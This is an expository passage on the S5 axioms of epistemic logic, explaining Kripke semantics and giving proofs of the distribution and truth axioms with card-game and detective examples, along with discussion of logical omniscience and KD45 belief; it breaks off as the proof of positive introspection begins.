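# The S5 axioms of knowledge and how they are proved from Kripke semantics

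## Kripke models and what it means to prove an axiom of knowledge

Epistemic logic studies reasoning about knowledge and belief. Most work in the field explains knowledge through possible worlds, or ways things might be. An agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open, and the agent knows a fact when it holds in every world left open. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world open to the walker, so the walker knows that it is sunny there. It is sunny in London in some of those worlds and raining in others, so the walker does not know whether it is sunny in London.

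S5 is the standard system of principles for knowledge in this sense, with four core axioms. Agents who know an implication and its "if" part also know its "then" part. Whatever they know is true. If they know something, they know that they know it, and if they do not know something, they know that they do not. In plain English, these axioms look like psychological claims, and philosophers have disputed them for decades. Under the possible-worlds definition of "knows", each becomes a mathematical statement about worlds and the links between them, which can be proved in a few lines if the links have the right properties. Proving an axiom of knowledge means giving such a proof. This differs from deriving theorems inside a proof system, where the axioms are starting points and need no proof.

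The name S5 is older than the logic of knowledge. It comes from an appendix to *Symbolic Logic* (1932), where C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford set out five systems of necessity and implication, S1 to S5, of which S5 was the strongest. Cresswell's *Modal Logic before Kripke* traces the list to extra axioms that Oskar Becker had proposed in 1930. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* (2010), Saul Kripke's 1959 paper modeled S5 with only a set of worlds and defined necessity as truth in all of them. His 1963 paper added a relation between worlds and matched different kinds of relation to different systems. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) applied possible worlds to knowledge, extending G. H. von Wright's work from 1951. Economists and computer scientists then made S5 the usual choice for knowledge by linking two worlds when an agent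 cannot tell them apart from the information it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits this reading to the computer scientist Daniel Lehmann (1984), with an equivalent framework in the work of the economist Robert Aumann (1976).

### The language

The formal language has atomic sentences p, q and so on, each standing for a basic fact, and a finite group of agents numbered 1 to n. All other formulas are built from the atomic sentences with three operations. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") and, for each agent i, K_i φ ("agent i knows φ"). We write φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.

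M_i φ is short for ¬K_i ¬φ, which means that agent i does not know that φ is false, i.e. considers φ possible. K_i is related to M_i as "all" is to "some".

Because K_i applies to any formula, it also applies to formulas that already contain knowledge operators. K_1 K_2 p means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows p. Fagin and colleagues borrow a harder case from the Watergate scandal: Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. Let Dean be agent 1, Nixon agent 2 and p the sentence that the burglary took place. Dean then considers both answers possible, and the formula is

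M_1 K_2 K_1 K_2 p ∧ M_1 ¬K_2 K_1 K_2 p.

English speakers soon lose the thread of such sentences. The formula stays readable, and the definitions below give it an exact truth value.

The letter K has four uses in this literature. With a subscript, K_i is the knowledge operator. Axiom K is the distribution axiom, the first of the four principles above. System K is the weakest of the usual proof systems, with axiom K as its only axiom beyond propositional logic. Goldblatt notes in *Mathematical Modal Logic* (2005) that logicians named the system after Kripke. Fagin and colleagues also use a script K for the relation between worlds, which is written R here.

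### Models and truth

A Kripke model has three ingredients:

- a non-empty set of worlds;
- for each agent i, an accessibility relation R_i between worlds, where s R_i t means that agent i, at world s, cannot rule out world t;
- a valuation, which fixes the atomic sentences that are true at each world.

We can picture the worlds as dots and each relation as a set of arrows labelled with the agent's number. An arrow from s to t labelled 1 means that agent 1 considers t possible at s. The dots and arrows, without the valuation, form the model's frame.

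Truth is always truth at a world. The notation s ⊨ φ means that φ is true at s, and four clauses settle it for every formula, working from short formulas to longer ones:

- s ⊨ p, for an atomic sentence p, exactly when the valuation makes p true at s;
- s ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ is not true at s;
- s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when both φ and ψ are true at s;
- s ⊨ K_i φ exactly when t ⊨ φ for every world t with s R_i t.

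The last clause defines knowledge in this framework, and every proof of an axiom uses it. The clause for M_i also follows from it. M_i φ is true at s when K_i ¬φ is false there, which means that φ is true at some world t with s R_i t. If no arrow for agent i leaves s, then no world is accessible to i from s, and K_i φ is vacuously true at s for every φ, including contradictions.

A small model from Fagin and colleagues illustrates these clauses. It has three worlds, s, t and u, and one atomic sentence p, "it is sunny in San Francisco", which is true at s and u and false at t. Agent 1 cannot tell s from t, and agent 2 cannot tell s from u. Every world also has an arrow to itself for both agents. At s, agent 1 does not know p, because p is false at t. Agent 2 does know p, because p is true at both s and u. Agent 1 also knows that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny, because agent 2 knows p at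 s and knows ¬p at t. But agent 2 does not know that agent 1 does not know p, because agent 2 considers u possible, and at u agent 1 knows p.

The worlds s and u agree on every atomic sentence, but agent 1 knows p at u and not at s. What is true at a world therefore depends on its arrows as well as its atomic facts. Kripke's 1959 models could not contain two worlds with the same atomic facts. His 1963 models could, because they treated worlds as points and gave the valuation separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this change among the crucial steps towards the modern theory.

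### A deal of three cards

The running example is a card game, also from Fagin and colleagues. The deck has three cards, A, B and C. Players 1 and 2 each draw one and look at it, and the third card stays face down. (A,B) is the world in which player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. The six worlds are (A,B), (A,C), (B,A), (B,C), (C,A) and (C,B). The atomic sentences are 1A ("player 1 holds A"), 2B ("player 2 holds B") and so on.

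Each player sees one card and nothing else, so a player cannot tell two worlds apart when that player's own card is the same in both. This sorts the worlds into pairs:

- for player 1: (A,B) with (A,C); (B,A) with (B,C); (C,A) with (C,B);
- for player 2: (A,B) with (C,B); (A,C) with (B,C); (B,A) with (C,A).

Each player's arrows run both ways within a pair and from each world to itself, but never from one pair to another. The six worlds can be drawn as a hexagon whose sides alternate between player 1's arrows and player 2's.

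At (A,B), player 1 knows that player 2 holds B or C, because 2B ∨ 2C is true at both (A,B) and (A,C). Player 1 does not know 2B, because it is false at (A,C). Player 1 also knows that player 2 does not know 1A. At (A,B), player 2 cannot rule out (C,B), where player 1 holds C, and at (A,C), player 2 cannot rule out (B,C), where player 1 holds B. So ¬K_2 1A is true at both worlds that player 1 considers possible, and K_1 ¬K_2 1A is true at (A,B).

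The check passed through (B,C), a world that player 1 can rule out from (A,B) because player 1 holds card A. The model must still include (B,C) because, as far as player 1 knows, player 2 may consider it possible.

### From truth to validity

The sentence 2B is true at (A,B) but false at (A,C), so it is a poor candidate for a law of knowledge. Laws must hold more generally, and logicians distinguish several levels of generality.

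A formula is valid in a model when it is true at every world. In the card model, 1A ∨ 1B ∨ 1C is valid because player 1 holds some card in all six worlds. This validity depends on the valuation. If we keep the six worlds and their arrows but make all atomic sentences false at (A,B), the formula is false there and so is no longer valid.

A formula is valid on a frame when it is valid in every model that has that frame, whatever the valuation. K_1 1A → 1A meets this stricter condition on the card frame. Changing which atomic sentences are true at each world leaves the arrows unchanged, so every world still has an arrow to itself, and K_1 1A cannot be true at a world where 1A is false.

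Finally, a formula is valid in a class of models when it is valid in every model of the class. The classes of interest are defined by a property of the relations, such as every world having an arrow to itself for every agent. These properties concern only the arrows, so such a class contains every valuation on each of its frames. Shrinking a class can only add valid formulas, because each formula then has fewer models in which to fail. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) uses the name S5 both for a proof system and, in a different typeface, for the class of models whose relations are equivalence relations.

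The formulas K_i(p ∨ ¬p) and K_i p ∨ K_i ¬p are easy to confuse. The first is valid in every class of models because p ∨ ¬p is true at every world. The second, which means that agent i knows whether p, is not valid, because it is false at (A,B), where player 1 does not know whether player 2 holds B.

An axiom such as K_i φ → φ is a schema, a pattern with infinitely many instances, one for each agent i and each formula φ. For example, K_1 1A → 1A and K_2 ¬K_1 2B → ¬K_1 2B are both instances. Asserting the axiom means asserting every instance, so a proof must cover every formula, every agent, and every world of every model in the class. One instance that fails at one world of one such model is enough to refute the axiom.

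### Properties of the relation

The proofs of the axioms use a few properties that an accessibility relation may have. Below, s, t and u stand for any worlds, not necessarily distinct.

- A relation is reflexive when every world has an arrow to itself. The smallest example is one world with a loop. Take the loop away and the agent rules out the very world that is actual.
- It is serial when every world has at least one arrow leaving it. Two worlds with an arrow from s to t and a loop at t make a serial relation that is not reflexive, since s has no loop. Without the loop at t, that world is a dead end and the relation is not serial either.
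- It is symmetric when every arrow has a return arrow: if s R_i t, then t R_i s. A single one-way arrow between two worlds breaks it.
- It is transitive when every two-step route has a shortcut: if s R_i t and t R_i u, then s R_i u. Picture three worlds in a row, with an arrow from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Transitivity demands a direct arrow from the first to the third.
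- It is Euclidean when arrows from a common source link their targets: if s R_i t and s R_i u, then t R_i u. Picture a fork, with s at the base and t and u at the tips. Swapping t and u gives an arrow from u to t as well, and letting t and u be the same world gives a loop at each tip. The base s needs no loop.
- It is an equivalence relation when it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Such a relation divides the worlds into separate cells. Inside a cell every world has an arrow to every world, and no arrow crosses from one cell to another. With three worlds, s and t might form one cell and u another.

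Both relations in the card game are equivalence relations with three cells of two worlds each, because the worlds a player can rule out depend only on the card that player holds.

A relation is an equivalence relation exactly when it is reflexive and Euclidean. Suppose first that R_i is reflexive and Euclidean. If s R_i t, then reflexivity gives s R_i s, and the Euclidean property applied to s R_i t and s R_i s gives t R_i s, so R_i is symmetric. If s R_i t and t R_i u, then symmetry gives t R_i s, and the Euclidean property applied to t R_i s and t R_i u gives s R_i u, so R_i is transitive. Conversely, an equivalence relation is reflexive by definition, and every symmetric and transitive relation is Euclidean, because if s R_i t and s R_i u, then symmetry gives t R_i s and transitivity gives t R_i u.

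### The four axioms

| Axiom | Schema | In English | Property its proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (K) | K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ) | An agent who knows an implication and knows its "if" part knows its "then" part | None |
| Truth (T) | K_i φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Reflexive |
| Positive introspection (4) | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | An agent who knows something knows that she knows it | Transitive |
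| Negative introspection (5) | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | An agent who does not know something knows that she does not | Euclidean |

The card game illustrates each of the last three. The actual world is (A,B), and player 1 considers both (A,B) and (A,C) possible.

For T, let φ be 2B ∨ 2C. Player 1 knows φ at (A,B) because φ is true at both worlds player 1 considers possible there. One of them is (A,B) itself, so φ is true at (A,B), and the instance K_1(2B ∨ 2C) → (2B ∨ 2C) holds there.

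We can use the same φ to illustrate 4. To check whether player 1 knows that she knows φ, we look at the worlds open to her from each open world. From (A,B) these are (A,B) and (A,C), and from (A,C) they are the same two. K_1(2B ∨ 2C) is therefore true at both worlds, which makes K_1 K_1(2B ∨ 2C) true at (A,B).

For axiom 5, let φ be 2B. The world (A,C), where player 2 holds C, is accessible to player 1 from both (A,B) and (A,C), so K_1 2B is false at both worlds. Therefore K_1 ¬K_1 2B is true at (A,B), which means player 1 knows that she does not know which card player 2 has.

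### The shape of a direct proof

Three instances at one world of one model are a long way from the axioms themselves, and no amount of checking would close the gap, since the instances and the models are infinite in number. Fagin and colleagues prove the axioms by arguing about an arbitrary case. Each of the four is a conditional, and the argument runs through the same steps:

1. Fix any model in the class, any agent i and any world s, and let φ be any formula. Assume nothing else about them.
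2. Assume that the "if" part of the axiom is true at s. A conditional with a false "if" part is true automatically, so no other case needs attention.
3. Unfold the assumption with the truth clause. K_i φ at s turns into a statement about worlds: φ is true at every t with s R_i t.
4. Use the property of the relation to supply the arrow that the argument needs.
5. Fold the result back with the truth clause, read in the other direction, to reach the "then" part at s.

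Since s, the model, the agent and φ were arbitrary, the schema is valid in the whole class. The proof uses only the truth value of φ at certain worlds, not its structure, so a few lines can cover infinitely many formulas, however deeply they nest one agent's knowledge inside another's.

A simple example is the principle K_i φ → M_i φ, which means that an agent considers possible whatever it knows. The principle is valid in the class of models whose relations are serial. If K_i φ is true at any world s in such a model, then φ is true at every t with s R_i t. Because R_i is serial, at least one such t exists, so M_i φ is true at s by the clause for M_i.

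Without seriality, the argument fails at the fourth step. If no world is accessible to agent i from s, then K_i φ is true at s because there is no accessible world where φ is false, and M_i φ is false because there is none where φ is true. A single world with no arrows is therefore a counterexample to K_i φ → M_i φ, so the proof needs seriality.

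## The distribution axiom (K) and the necessitation rule

At (A,B) in the card game, player 1 knows that she holds card A. She also knows that if she holds A, then player 2 holds B or C. It seems to follow that she knows player 2 holds B or C. The distribution axiom, K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_i φ → K_i ψ), generalizes this step. It holds in every Kripke model, whatever its arrows.

### Proving the axiom

Take any model, any agent i, any world s and any formulas φ and ψ.

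1. Assume that K_i(φ → ψ) is true at s.
2. Assume that K_i φ is true at s as well.
3. Let t be any world with s R_i t.
4. By line 1 and the truth clause for K_i, φ → ψ is true at t.
5. By line 2 and the same clause, φ is true at t.
6. If ψ were false at t, then φ → ψ would be false there too. So ψ is true at t.
7. Since t was an arbitrary accessible world, ψ is true at all of them, and K_i ψ is true at s.
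8. So whenever K_i(φ → ψ) is true at s, K_i φ → K_i ψ is true there too. This is axiom K at s.

The proof needs no property of the relation, because lines 4 and 5 use only the arrow that line 3 introduced. If no arrow leaves s, K_i ψ is vacuously true at s and the axiom still holds. Fagin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the possible-worlds approach must accept K, however they change the relations.

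The proof needs a single agent, because lines 4 and 5 must be about the same worlds. For example, at (A,B), player 1 knows 1A. Player 2 knows 1A → (1A ∧ 2B), because player 2 holds B at both worlds player 2 considers possible. But neither player knows 1A ∧ 2B.

Many textbooks write the axiom as (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ. This is equivalent to the nested form above, since both formulas are false only when K_i φ and K_i(φ → ψ) are true and K_i ψ is false.

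The list of valid formulas in van Ditmarsch and colleagues misprints K as K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → ψ), omitting the last knowledge operator, although their definition of the proof system has the correct form. The misprinted formula fails at a world with no outgoing arrows where ψ is false, since K(φ → ψ) and Kφ are both vacuously true there. It is valid only if the relation is reflexive, so it implies the truth axiom.

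### Necessitation

Necessitation is the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is K_i φ. To show that it preserves validity, suppose φ is true at every world of some model, and take any world s in it. Every world accessible from s belongs to the model, so φ is true at all of them and K_i φ is true at s. Since s was arbitrary, K_i φ is true throughout the model. This argument uses no property of R_i either. It applies to each model separately, so the rule preserves validity on a frame and in any class of models.

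In the card model, 1A ∨ 1B ∨ 1C is true at all six worlds. Player 2 therefore knows it, player 1 knows that player 2 knows it, and so on to any depth. In any Kripke model, the agents know everything that is true at every world, such as the rules of the game being modeled.

The necessitation rule applies only to formulas that are true at every world. It is weaker than the schema φ → K_i φ, which would mean that agent i knows every truth. A model with two worlds refutes the schema. Let p be true at s and false at t, and give agent i arrows from each world to itself and to the other. Then p is true at s, but K_i p is false there because p is false at t. The relation is an equivalence relation, so the schema fails even in models where all four axioms hold. The model is not a counterexample to the rule, because p is not true at every world.

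### Two consequences

A proof in system K is a list of formulas in which each line is a propositional tautology, an instance of axiom K or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The rules are modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and necessitation. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i φ in four lines:

1. (φ ∧ ψ) → φ (tautology)
2. K_i((φ ∧ ψ) → φ) (necessitation, line 1)
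3. K_i((φ ∧ ψ) → φ) → (K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i φ) (axiom K)
4. K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i φ (modus ponens, lines 2 and 3)

The same steps give K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i ψ, and propositional logic combines the results into K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → (K_i φ ∧ K_i ψ). The converse needs K twice:

1. φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) (tautology)
2. K_i(φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ))) (necessitation, line 1)
3. K_i φ → K_i(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) (axiom K and modus ponens)
4. K_i(ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) → (K_i ψ → K_i(φ ∧ ψ)) (axiom K)
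5. (K_i φ ∧ K_i ψ) → K_i(φ ∧ ψ) (propositional logic, lines 3 and 4)

So knowing a conjunction is equivalent to knowing both of its parts. But a player can know a disjunction without knowing either part. For example, at (A,B), player 1 knows 2B ∨ 2C but knows neither 2B nor 2C.

In the four-line proof, any other theorem of the form φ → ψ could replace the tautology on line 1. So if φ → ψ is a theorem, K_i φ → K_i ψ is a theorem too. Likewise, if φ → ψ is valid in a class of models, then K_i(φ → ψ) is valid there by necessitation, and so K_i φ → K_i ψ is valid there by K. Agents in Kripke models therefore know every logical consequence of what they know.

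### Why the usual deduction theorem fails

These proofs would be shorter if we could assume K_i(φ ∧ ψ), derive K_i φ and conclude that K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i φ is a theorem. Propositional logic allows this shortcut through its deduction theorem, which states that if ψ is derivable from the assumption φ, then φ → ψ is provable without assumptions.

The chapter *Completeness and Complexity* in Fagin and colleagues' book gives a short argument that the deduction theorem fails for system K. Suppose an assumption may be a line in a proof and the rules apply to it like any other line. Then necessitation derives K_i p from the assumption p, so by the deduction theorem p → K_i p would be a theorem. But system K proves only valid formulas, and the two-world model shows that p → K_i p is not valid.

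Textbooks disagree about whether the deduction theorem holds for modal logic. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, quote Brian Chellas's 1980 textbook, which states the theorem and leaves its "rather easy" proof as an exercise. Several later works claim that the theorem fails. Hakli and Negri trace the conflict to the treatment of assumptions. In an ordinary proof, every line is a theorem and holds at every world, so necessitation can be applied to any line. But an assumption such as "it is raining" may hold at one world and not at others, so we may not conclude from it that it is necessarily raining. Predicate logic has a similar restriction, since we may not conclude from the assumption that x is even that every number is even.

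If necessitation applies only to lines that depend on no assumptions, the deduction theorem holds again. Hakli and Negri prove it by induction on the derivation of ψ from φ. Most of the proof is the same as in propositional logic. The new case is a derivation whose last line, K_i χ, comes from χ by necessitation. Since χ depends on no assumptions, K_i χ is a theorem, and φ → K_i χ follows from it by propositional logic.

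Alexander Chagrov and Michael Zakharyaschev instead keep the unrestricted rule and weaken the deduction theorem. If a derivation of ψ applies necessitation m times to lines that depend on φ, their version for one agent gives (φ ∧ Kφ ∧ KKφ ∧ …) → ψ, with up to m knowledge operators in front of φ. For the step from p to Kp, it gives (p ∧ Kp) → Kp, which is trivially true. Hakli and Negri's fix is simpler because it keeps the usual deduction theorem and leaves the theorems of system K unchanged.

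Researchers are still studying which modal logics have deduction theorems. Algebraists study a property called additivity, which for knowledge amounts to the distribution of K_i over "and". Additivity is enough for a deduction theorem, though the theorem's exact form varies with the derivation. Gyenis, Molnár and Öztürk (2026) prove in *More on Modal Logics and Deduction* that additivity is not necessary. They construct logics, as many as there are real numbers, that have a deduction theorem even though their operators are what they call "strongly non-additive".

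### What the axiom depends on

K depends on defining knowledge as truth at all accessible worlds, and it can fail under a different truth clause. *Non-normal modal logics* calls possible-worlds semantics a "straitjacket" because the semantics imposes both K and necessitation on every application.

A neighbourhood model has the worlds and valuation of a Kripke model but no accessibility relation. Instead, each agent has a list of sets of worlds at each world, which specifies what the agent knows there. K_i φ is true at s when the set of worlds where φ is true is on agent i's list at s.

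The online textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* uses the example of a detective with three suspects: a butler, a cook and a gardener. Exactly one of them is guilty. The butler did it in world b, the cook in world c and the gardener in world g.

| World | Sets on the detective's list |
|---|---|
| b | {b, c}, {b, g}, {b, c, g} |
| c | {b, c, g} |
| g | {b, c, g} |

Let φ be "the gardener is innocent", which is true at b and c, and let ψ be "the butler did it", which is true only at b. The implication φ → ψ is false only at c, so it is true at b and g. At b, the sets {b, c} and {b, g} are both on the list, so the detective knows φ and knows φ → ψ. But {b} is not on the list, so the detective does not know ψ, and K fails. We can think of the detective as having cleared both the gardener and the cook but not yet having put the two findings together.

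No accessibility relation could produce this list. In a Kripke model, an agent knows φ when the set of worlds where φ is true contains every accessible world. If {b, c} and {b, g} both contain every accessible world, then no world other than b is accessible, so the detective knows that the butler did it.

Some other principles still hold in this model. Each world's list contains only sets that include that world, so whatever the detective knows is true. The set of all three worlds is on every list, so necessitation holds. If a set is on a list, so is every set that contains it, so the detective knows whatever follows from any single thing the detective knows. K fails because K_i φ ∧ K_i ψ does not imply K_i(φ ∧ ψ) in this model. If it did, K would hold, because ψ follows from the conjunction of φ and φ → ψ.

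### Logical omniscience

K rules out an agent who knows φ and φ → ψ but does not know ψ. Most people meet this requirement in simple cases. If they know that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, they also know that the match is off. But agents who obey both K and necessitation know everything that follows from what they know, however long the argument, which is the problem of logical omniscience. To see why, suppose that ψ follows from φ_1, …, φ_m and that agent i knows each of these premises. Then φ_1 → (φ_2 → … (φ_m → ψ)) is valid, so i knows it by necessitation, and m applications of K give K_i ψ. The completeness proof uses the same chain of steps.

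Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate it with a date, July 26, 5018. Suppose that an agent knows today's date, today's day of the week and the rules of the calendar, including the rule for leap years. These facts settle the day of the week on July 26, 5018, so by K the agent already knows it. Most readers know all of these facts too, but few could name the day without working it out. (It is a Sunday. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, and July 26, 1818, was a Sunday.)

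Necessitation is a problem even for agents with no information about the world, because it makes them know every theorem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that deciding whether a formula is valid is co-NP-complete even in propositional logic. A quick method that worked for all formulas would imply that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

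*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962, and notes that recent work treats it as a family of principles. Under these principles, agents may know whatever is equivalent to something they know, every conjunction of things they know, or everything that follows from what they know. Some of them do not hold for the detective in the neighbourhood model, but the first does. The lists contain sets of worlds, so if two formulas are true at the same worlds, the detective knows both or neither.

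The calendar example is a successful objection to K as a law of ordinary human knowledge. The proof of K is still correct, so the question is what K_i stands for, or whether to change its definition.

### Replies and their costs

One reply keeps the definition and reads K_i as implicit knowledge, as *Logic 2: Modal Logic* proposes. On this reading, agents implicitly know whatever follows from what they know, whether or not they realize it. K_i φ then describes the agent's information, and K is plainly true. This suits many uses in computer science and economics. For example, if a processor can read the variables x and y, then "the processor knows φ" means only that φ holds in every state of the system where x and y have their current values. The processor need not have derived φ. We can also treat K as describing ideal agents who draw every conclusion immediately.

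The drawback is a weaker connection between knowledge and action. In a well-known puzzle, children must work out from one another's answers whether they have mud on their own foreheads. Fagin and colleagues point out that a child who is not very bright may have enough information to answer and still be unable to. Cryptography is a harder case. Someone who knows a large number implicitly knows its prime factors, but codes that rely on such numbers are useful because intruders cannot find the factors in a reasonable time. An intruder who has found the factors and one who has not both know them implicitly.

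The alternatives change the truth clause. Halpern and Pucella compare several in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In the awareness approach, each agent is aware of a particular set of formulas at each world. K_i φ is true at a world when agent i is aware of φ there and φ is true at every accessible world. Lines 1 to 6 of the proof of K still hold, but line 7 fails because an agent may be unaware of ψ even when ψ is true at every accessible world.

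How much this helps depends on the awareness sets. Economists usually assume that an agent is unaware of certain atomic sentences and of exactly the formulas that contain them. K still holds under this assumption, because anyone aware of φ → ψ is aware of every atomic sentence in ψ and therefore of ψ. Necessitation fails, because an agent unaware of p does not know the tautology p ∨ ¬p. This version works for people who lack a concept, and such unawareness is also an objection to negative introspection. It does not solve the calendar problem, because someone who has all the concepts in the question still automatically knows the answer.

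If awareness sets may contain any formulas, the calendar problem disappears, but the laws of knowledge no longer hold. Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite list of formulas, some awareness model has an agent who knows exactly those formulas, provided that agents are allowed to consider no world possible. A list that contains φ and φ → ψ but not ψ refutes K, and other lists refute the other axioms. The only formulas that remain valid are those of propositional logic, with each K_i φ treated as a separate atomic sentence. Requiring the actual world to be accessible makes the truth axiom valid again, but not K. The modeler must also explain where the awareness sets come from. Logicians are still developing the approach, for instance in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025).

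Another approach lets agents consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic may fail. Each impossible world has a list of the formulas that are true there, and the list can include φ and φ → ψ without ψ. Line 6 of the proof then fails. For example, an agent who has not done the calculation may consider a world possible where all the rules of the calendar hold and July 26, 5018, is a Tuesday. This is perhaps the more natural picture of someone who has not worked out an answer, but it has the same drawback. Unless we restrict the impossible worlds, no axiom of knowledge remains valid, and any restriction needs a justification.

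The approaches differ once agents also assign probabilities. The probabilities of φ and ¬φ still add up to 1 in awareness models, but they need not in impossible-worlds models, because an agent can give positive probability to a world where both formulas are true or where neither is. Halpern and Pucella conclude that impossible worlds extend more naturally to the errors that people with limited resources make about probability.

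If we know what algorithm an agent reasons with, we can define K_i φ as true when that algorithm answers "yes" to φ. Halpern and Pucella apply this definition to the Dolev-Yao model, the standard model of an attacker in computer security. The attacker can take intercepted messages apart and decrypt them with keys it already has, but it cannot break the encryption. Its knowledge depends on these abilities and on the messages it has intercepted, so the model doesn't need awareness sets or impossible worlds. Under this definition, K holds only for agents whose algorithm answers "yes" to ψ whenever it answers "yes" to both φ and φ → ψ.

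## The truth axiom (T) and positive introspection (4)

Unlike axiom K, T and 4 depend on properties of the accessibility relation. T requires the relation to be reflexive, 4 requires it to be transitive, and each proof uses only that one property.

### Proving T

Take any model in which R_i is reflexive, any world s and any formula φ.

1. Assume that K_i φ is true at s.
2. By the truth clause for K_i, φ is true at every world t with s R_i t.
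3. Since R_i is reflexive, s R_i s.
4. So φ is true at s.

The proof uses only one arrow, the loop at s, so T holds at any world with a loop, even if other worlds in the model have none.

The axiom has a dual form, φ → M_i φ, which means that an agent never rules out anything true. Substituting ¬φ for φ in T gives K_i ¬φ → ¬φ. The contrapositive is φ → ¬K_i ¬φ, and ¬K_i ¬φ is M_i φ. We can also prove the dual form directly. If φ is true at s, then M_i φ is true at s because s is accessible from itself. At (A,B) in the card game, for example, player 1 does not know that player 2 holds B, but she must consider it possible because it is true.

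Philosophers argue about T less than about the other axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it uncontroversial and adds that most philosophers would reject any model of knowledge that violated it. According to Fagin and colleagues, philosophers have taken T to be the main difference between knowledge and belief, since a person can believe something false but cannot know it.

### A model in which T fails

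Take two worlds, s and t, where the only arrows are one from s to t and a loop at t, and p is true only at t. The only world accessible from s is t, so K_i p is true at s. But p is false at s, so K_i p → p is false there.

A single world with no arrows would also refute T. But it refutes K_i φ → M_i φ as well, so it leaves open whether that principle and the two introspection axioms could together imply T. The two-world model shows that they do not, because its relation has all three of the properties that their proofs use:

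- It is serial, because an arrow leaves each world.
- It is transitive. The only two-step routes are from s to t to t and from t to t to t, and their shortcuts are the arrow from s to t and the loop at t.
- It is Euclidean. Every arrow ends at t, so two arrows from a common source both lead to t, and the property requires only the loop at t.

We can also check the introspection axioms directly. Only t is accessible from s and from t, so any formula K_i φ has the same truth value at both worlds. If K_i φ is true at s, it is also true at t, so K_i K_i φ is true at s. If K_i φ is false at s, it is also false at t, so K_i ¬K_i φ is true at s. The same reasoning applies at t.

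Modus ponens and necessitation preserve truth throughout a model, so everything derivable from K, 4, 5 and K_i φ → M_i φ is true at both worlds. But K_i p → p is false at one of them, so T cannot be derived from those axioms.

The relation in this model is not symmetric, because no arrow returns from t to s. Any serial and transitive relation that lacks reflexivity must lack symmetry too. Seriality gives each world s an arrow to some world t. Symmetry would then give an arrow from t back to s, and transitivity would give an arrow from s to itself. An exercise in *Logic 2* is to find the flaw in the argument that symmetry and transitivity alone imply reflexivity. The flaw is assuming, without seriality, that s has an arrow to some world. The relation on a single world with no arrows is symmetric and transitive, because both properties only constrain existing arrows, but it is not reflexive.

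There is a matching derivation of T from other axioms. It uses axiom B, φ → K_i M_i φ, which means that if something is true, the agent knows that she considers it possible. B is valid in models whose relations are symmetric. If φ is true at s and s R_i t, then symmetry gives t R_i s, so M_i φ is true at t. Since t was an arbitrary accessible world, K_i M_i φ is true at s. The dual form of B is M_i K_i φ → φ, and T follows in three steps:

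1. K_i φ → K_i K_i φ (axiom 4)
2. K_i K_i φ → M_i K_i φ (an instance of K_i φ → M_i φ)
3. M_i K_i φ → φ (dual form of B)

### Belief, axiom D and KD45

The two-world model fits an example from *Completeness and Complexity*, in which Fred refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry is taking illegal drugs, although Fred's information does not rule it out. Let p be "Harry is drug-free". Harry takes drugs at s but not at t, and in both worlds Fred considers only t possible. At s, Fred might claim to know p even though it is false. Some philosophers hold that we should say only that he believes it.

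To model belief, we can keep the operator K_i, read it as "agent i believes" and drop T. Fred's beliefs are false but consistent, and epistemic logicians usually require at least consistency. The consistency axiom, D, is K_i φ → M_i φ, the principle whose proof needed only seriality. It is equivalent to ¬K_i(φ ∧ ¬φ), which says that the agent does not believe a contradiction, because an agent believes a conjunction exactly when she believes both of its parts. D is weaker than T, since every reflexive relation is serial. We can also derive D from T by chaining K_i φ → φ with φ → M_i φ.

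Replacing T with D in S5 gives the system KD45, which consists of K, D, 4 and 5 with the usual rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many authors use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. The models of KD45 are those whose relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

In these models, when there is a single agent, the worlds accessible from the actual world s form a set, which is non-empty by seriality. By the Euclidean property, each world in this set has an arrow to every world in the set, including itself, and by transitivity none has an arrow to a world outside it. So *Completeness and Complexity* represents a believer by one actual world and a non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent's beliefs are all true if the actual world belongs to the set, but some may be false if it does not, as in Fred's case.

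Fred cannot discover his mistake by introspection. The only world he considers possible is t, where he believes p and p is true, so K_i p → p is true there. He therefore believes that if he believes Harry is drug-free, then Harry is drug-free. More generally, K_i(K_i φ → φ) is valid when the logic of belief is KD45, which *Logic 2* sets as an exercise. The Euclidean property puts a loop at every world that an arrow reaches, and T holds at any world with a loop. So T is true at every world a KD45 agent considers possible, even when it is false at the actual one. Such agents never consider it possible that a particular belief of theirs is mistaken. Most people are less confident than that, so KD45 idealizes belief much as S5 idealizes knowledge.

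### Proving positive introspection

Now take any model in which R_i is transitive, any world s and any formula φ. Reflexivity is not needed.

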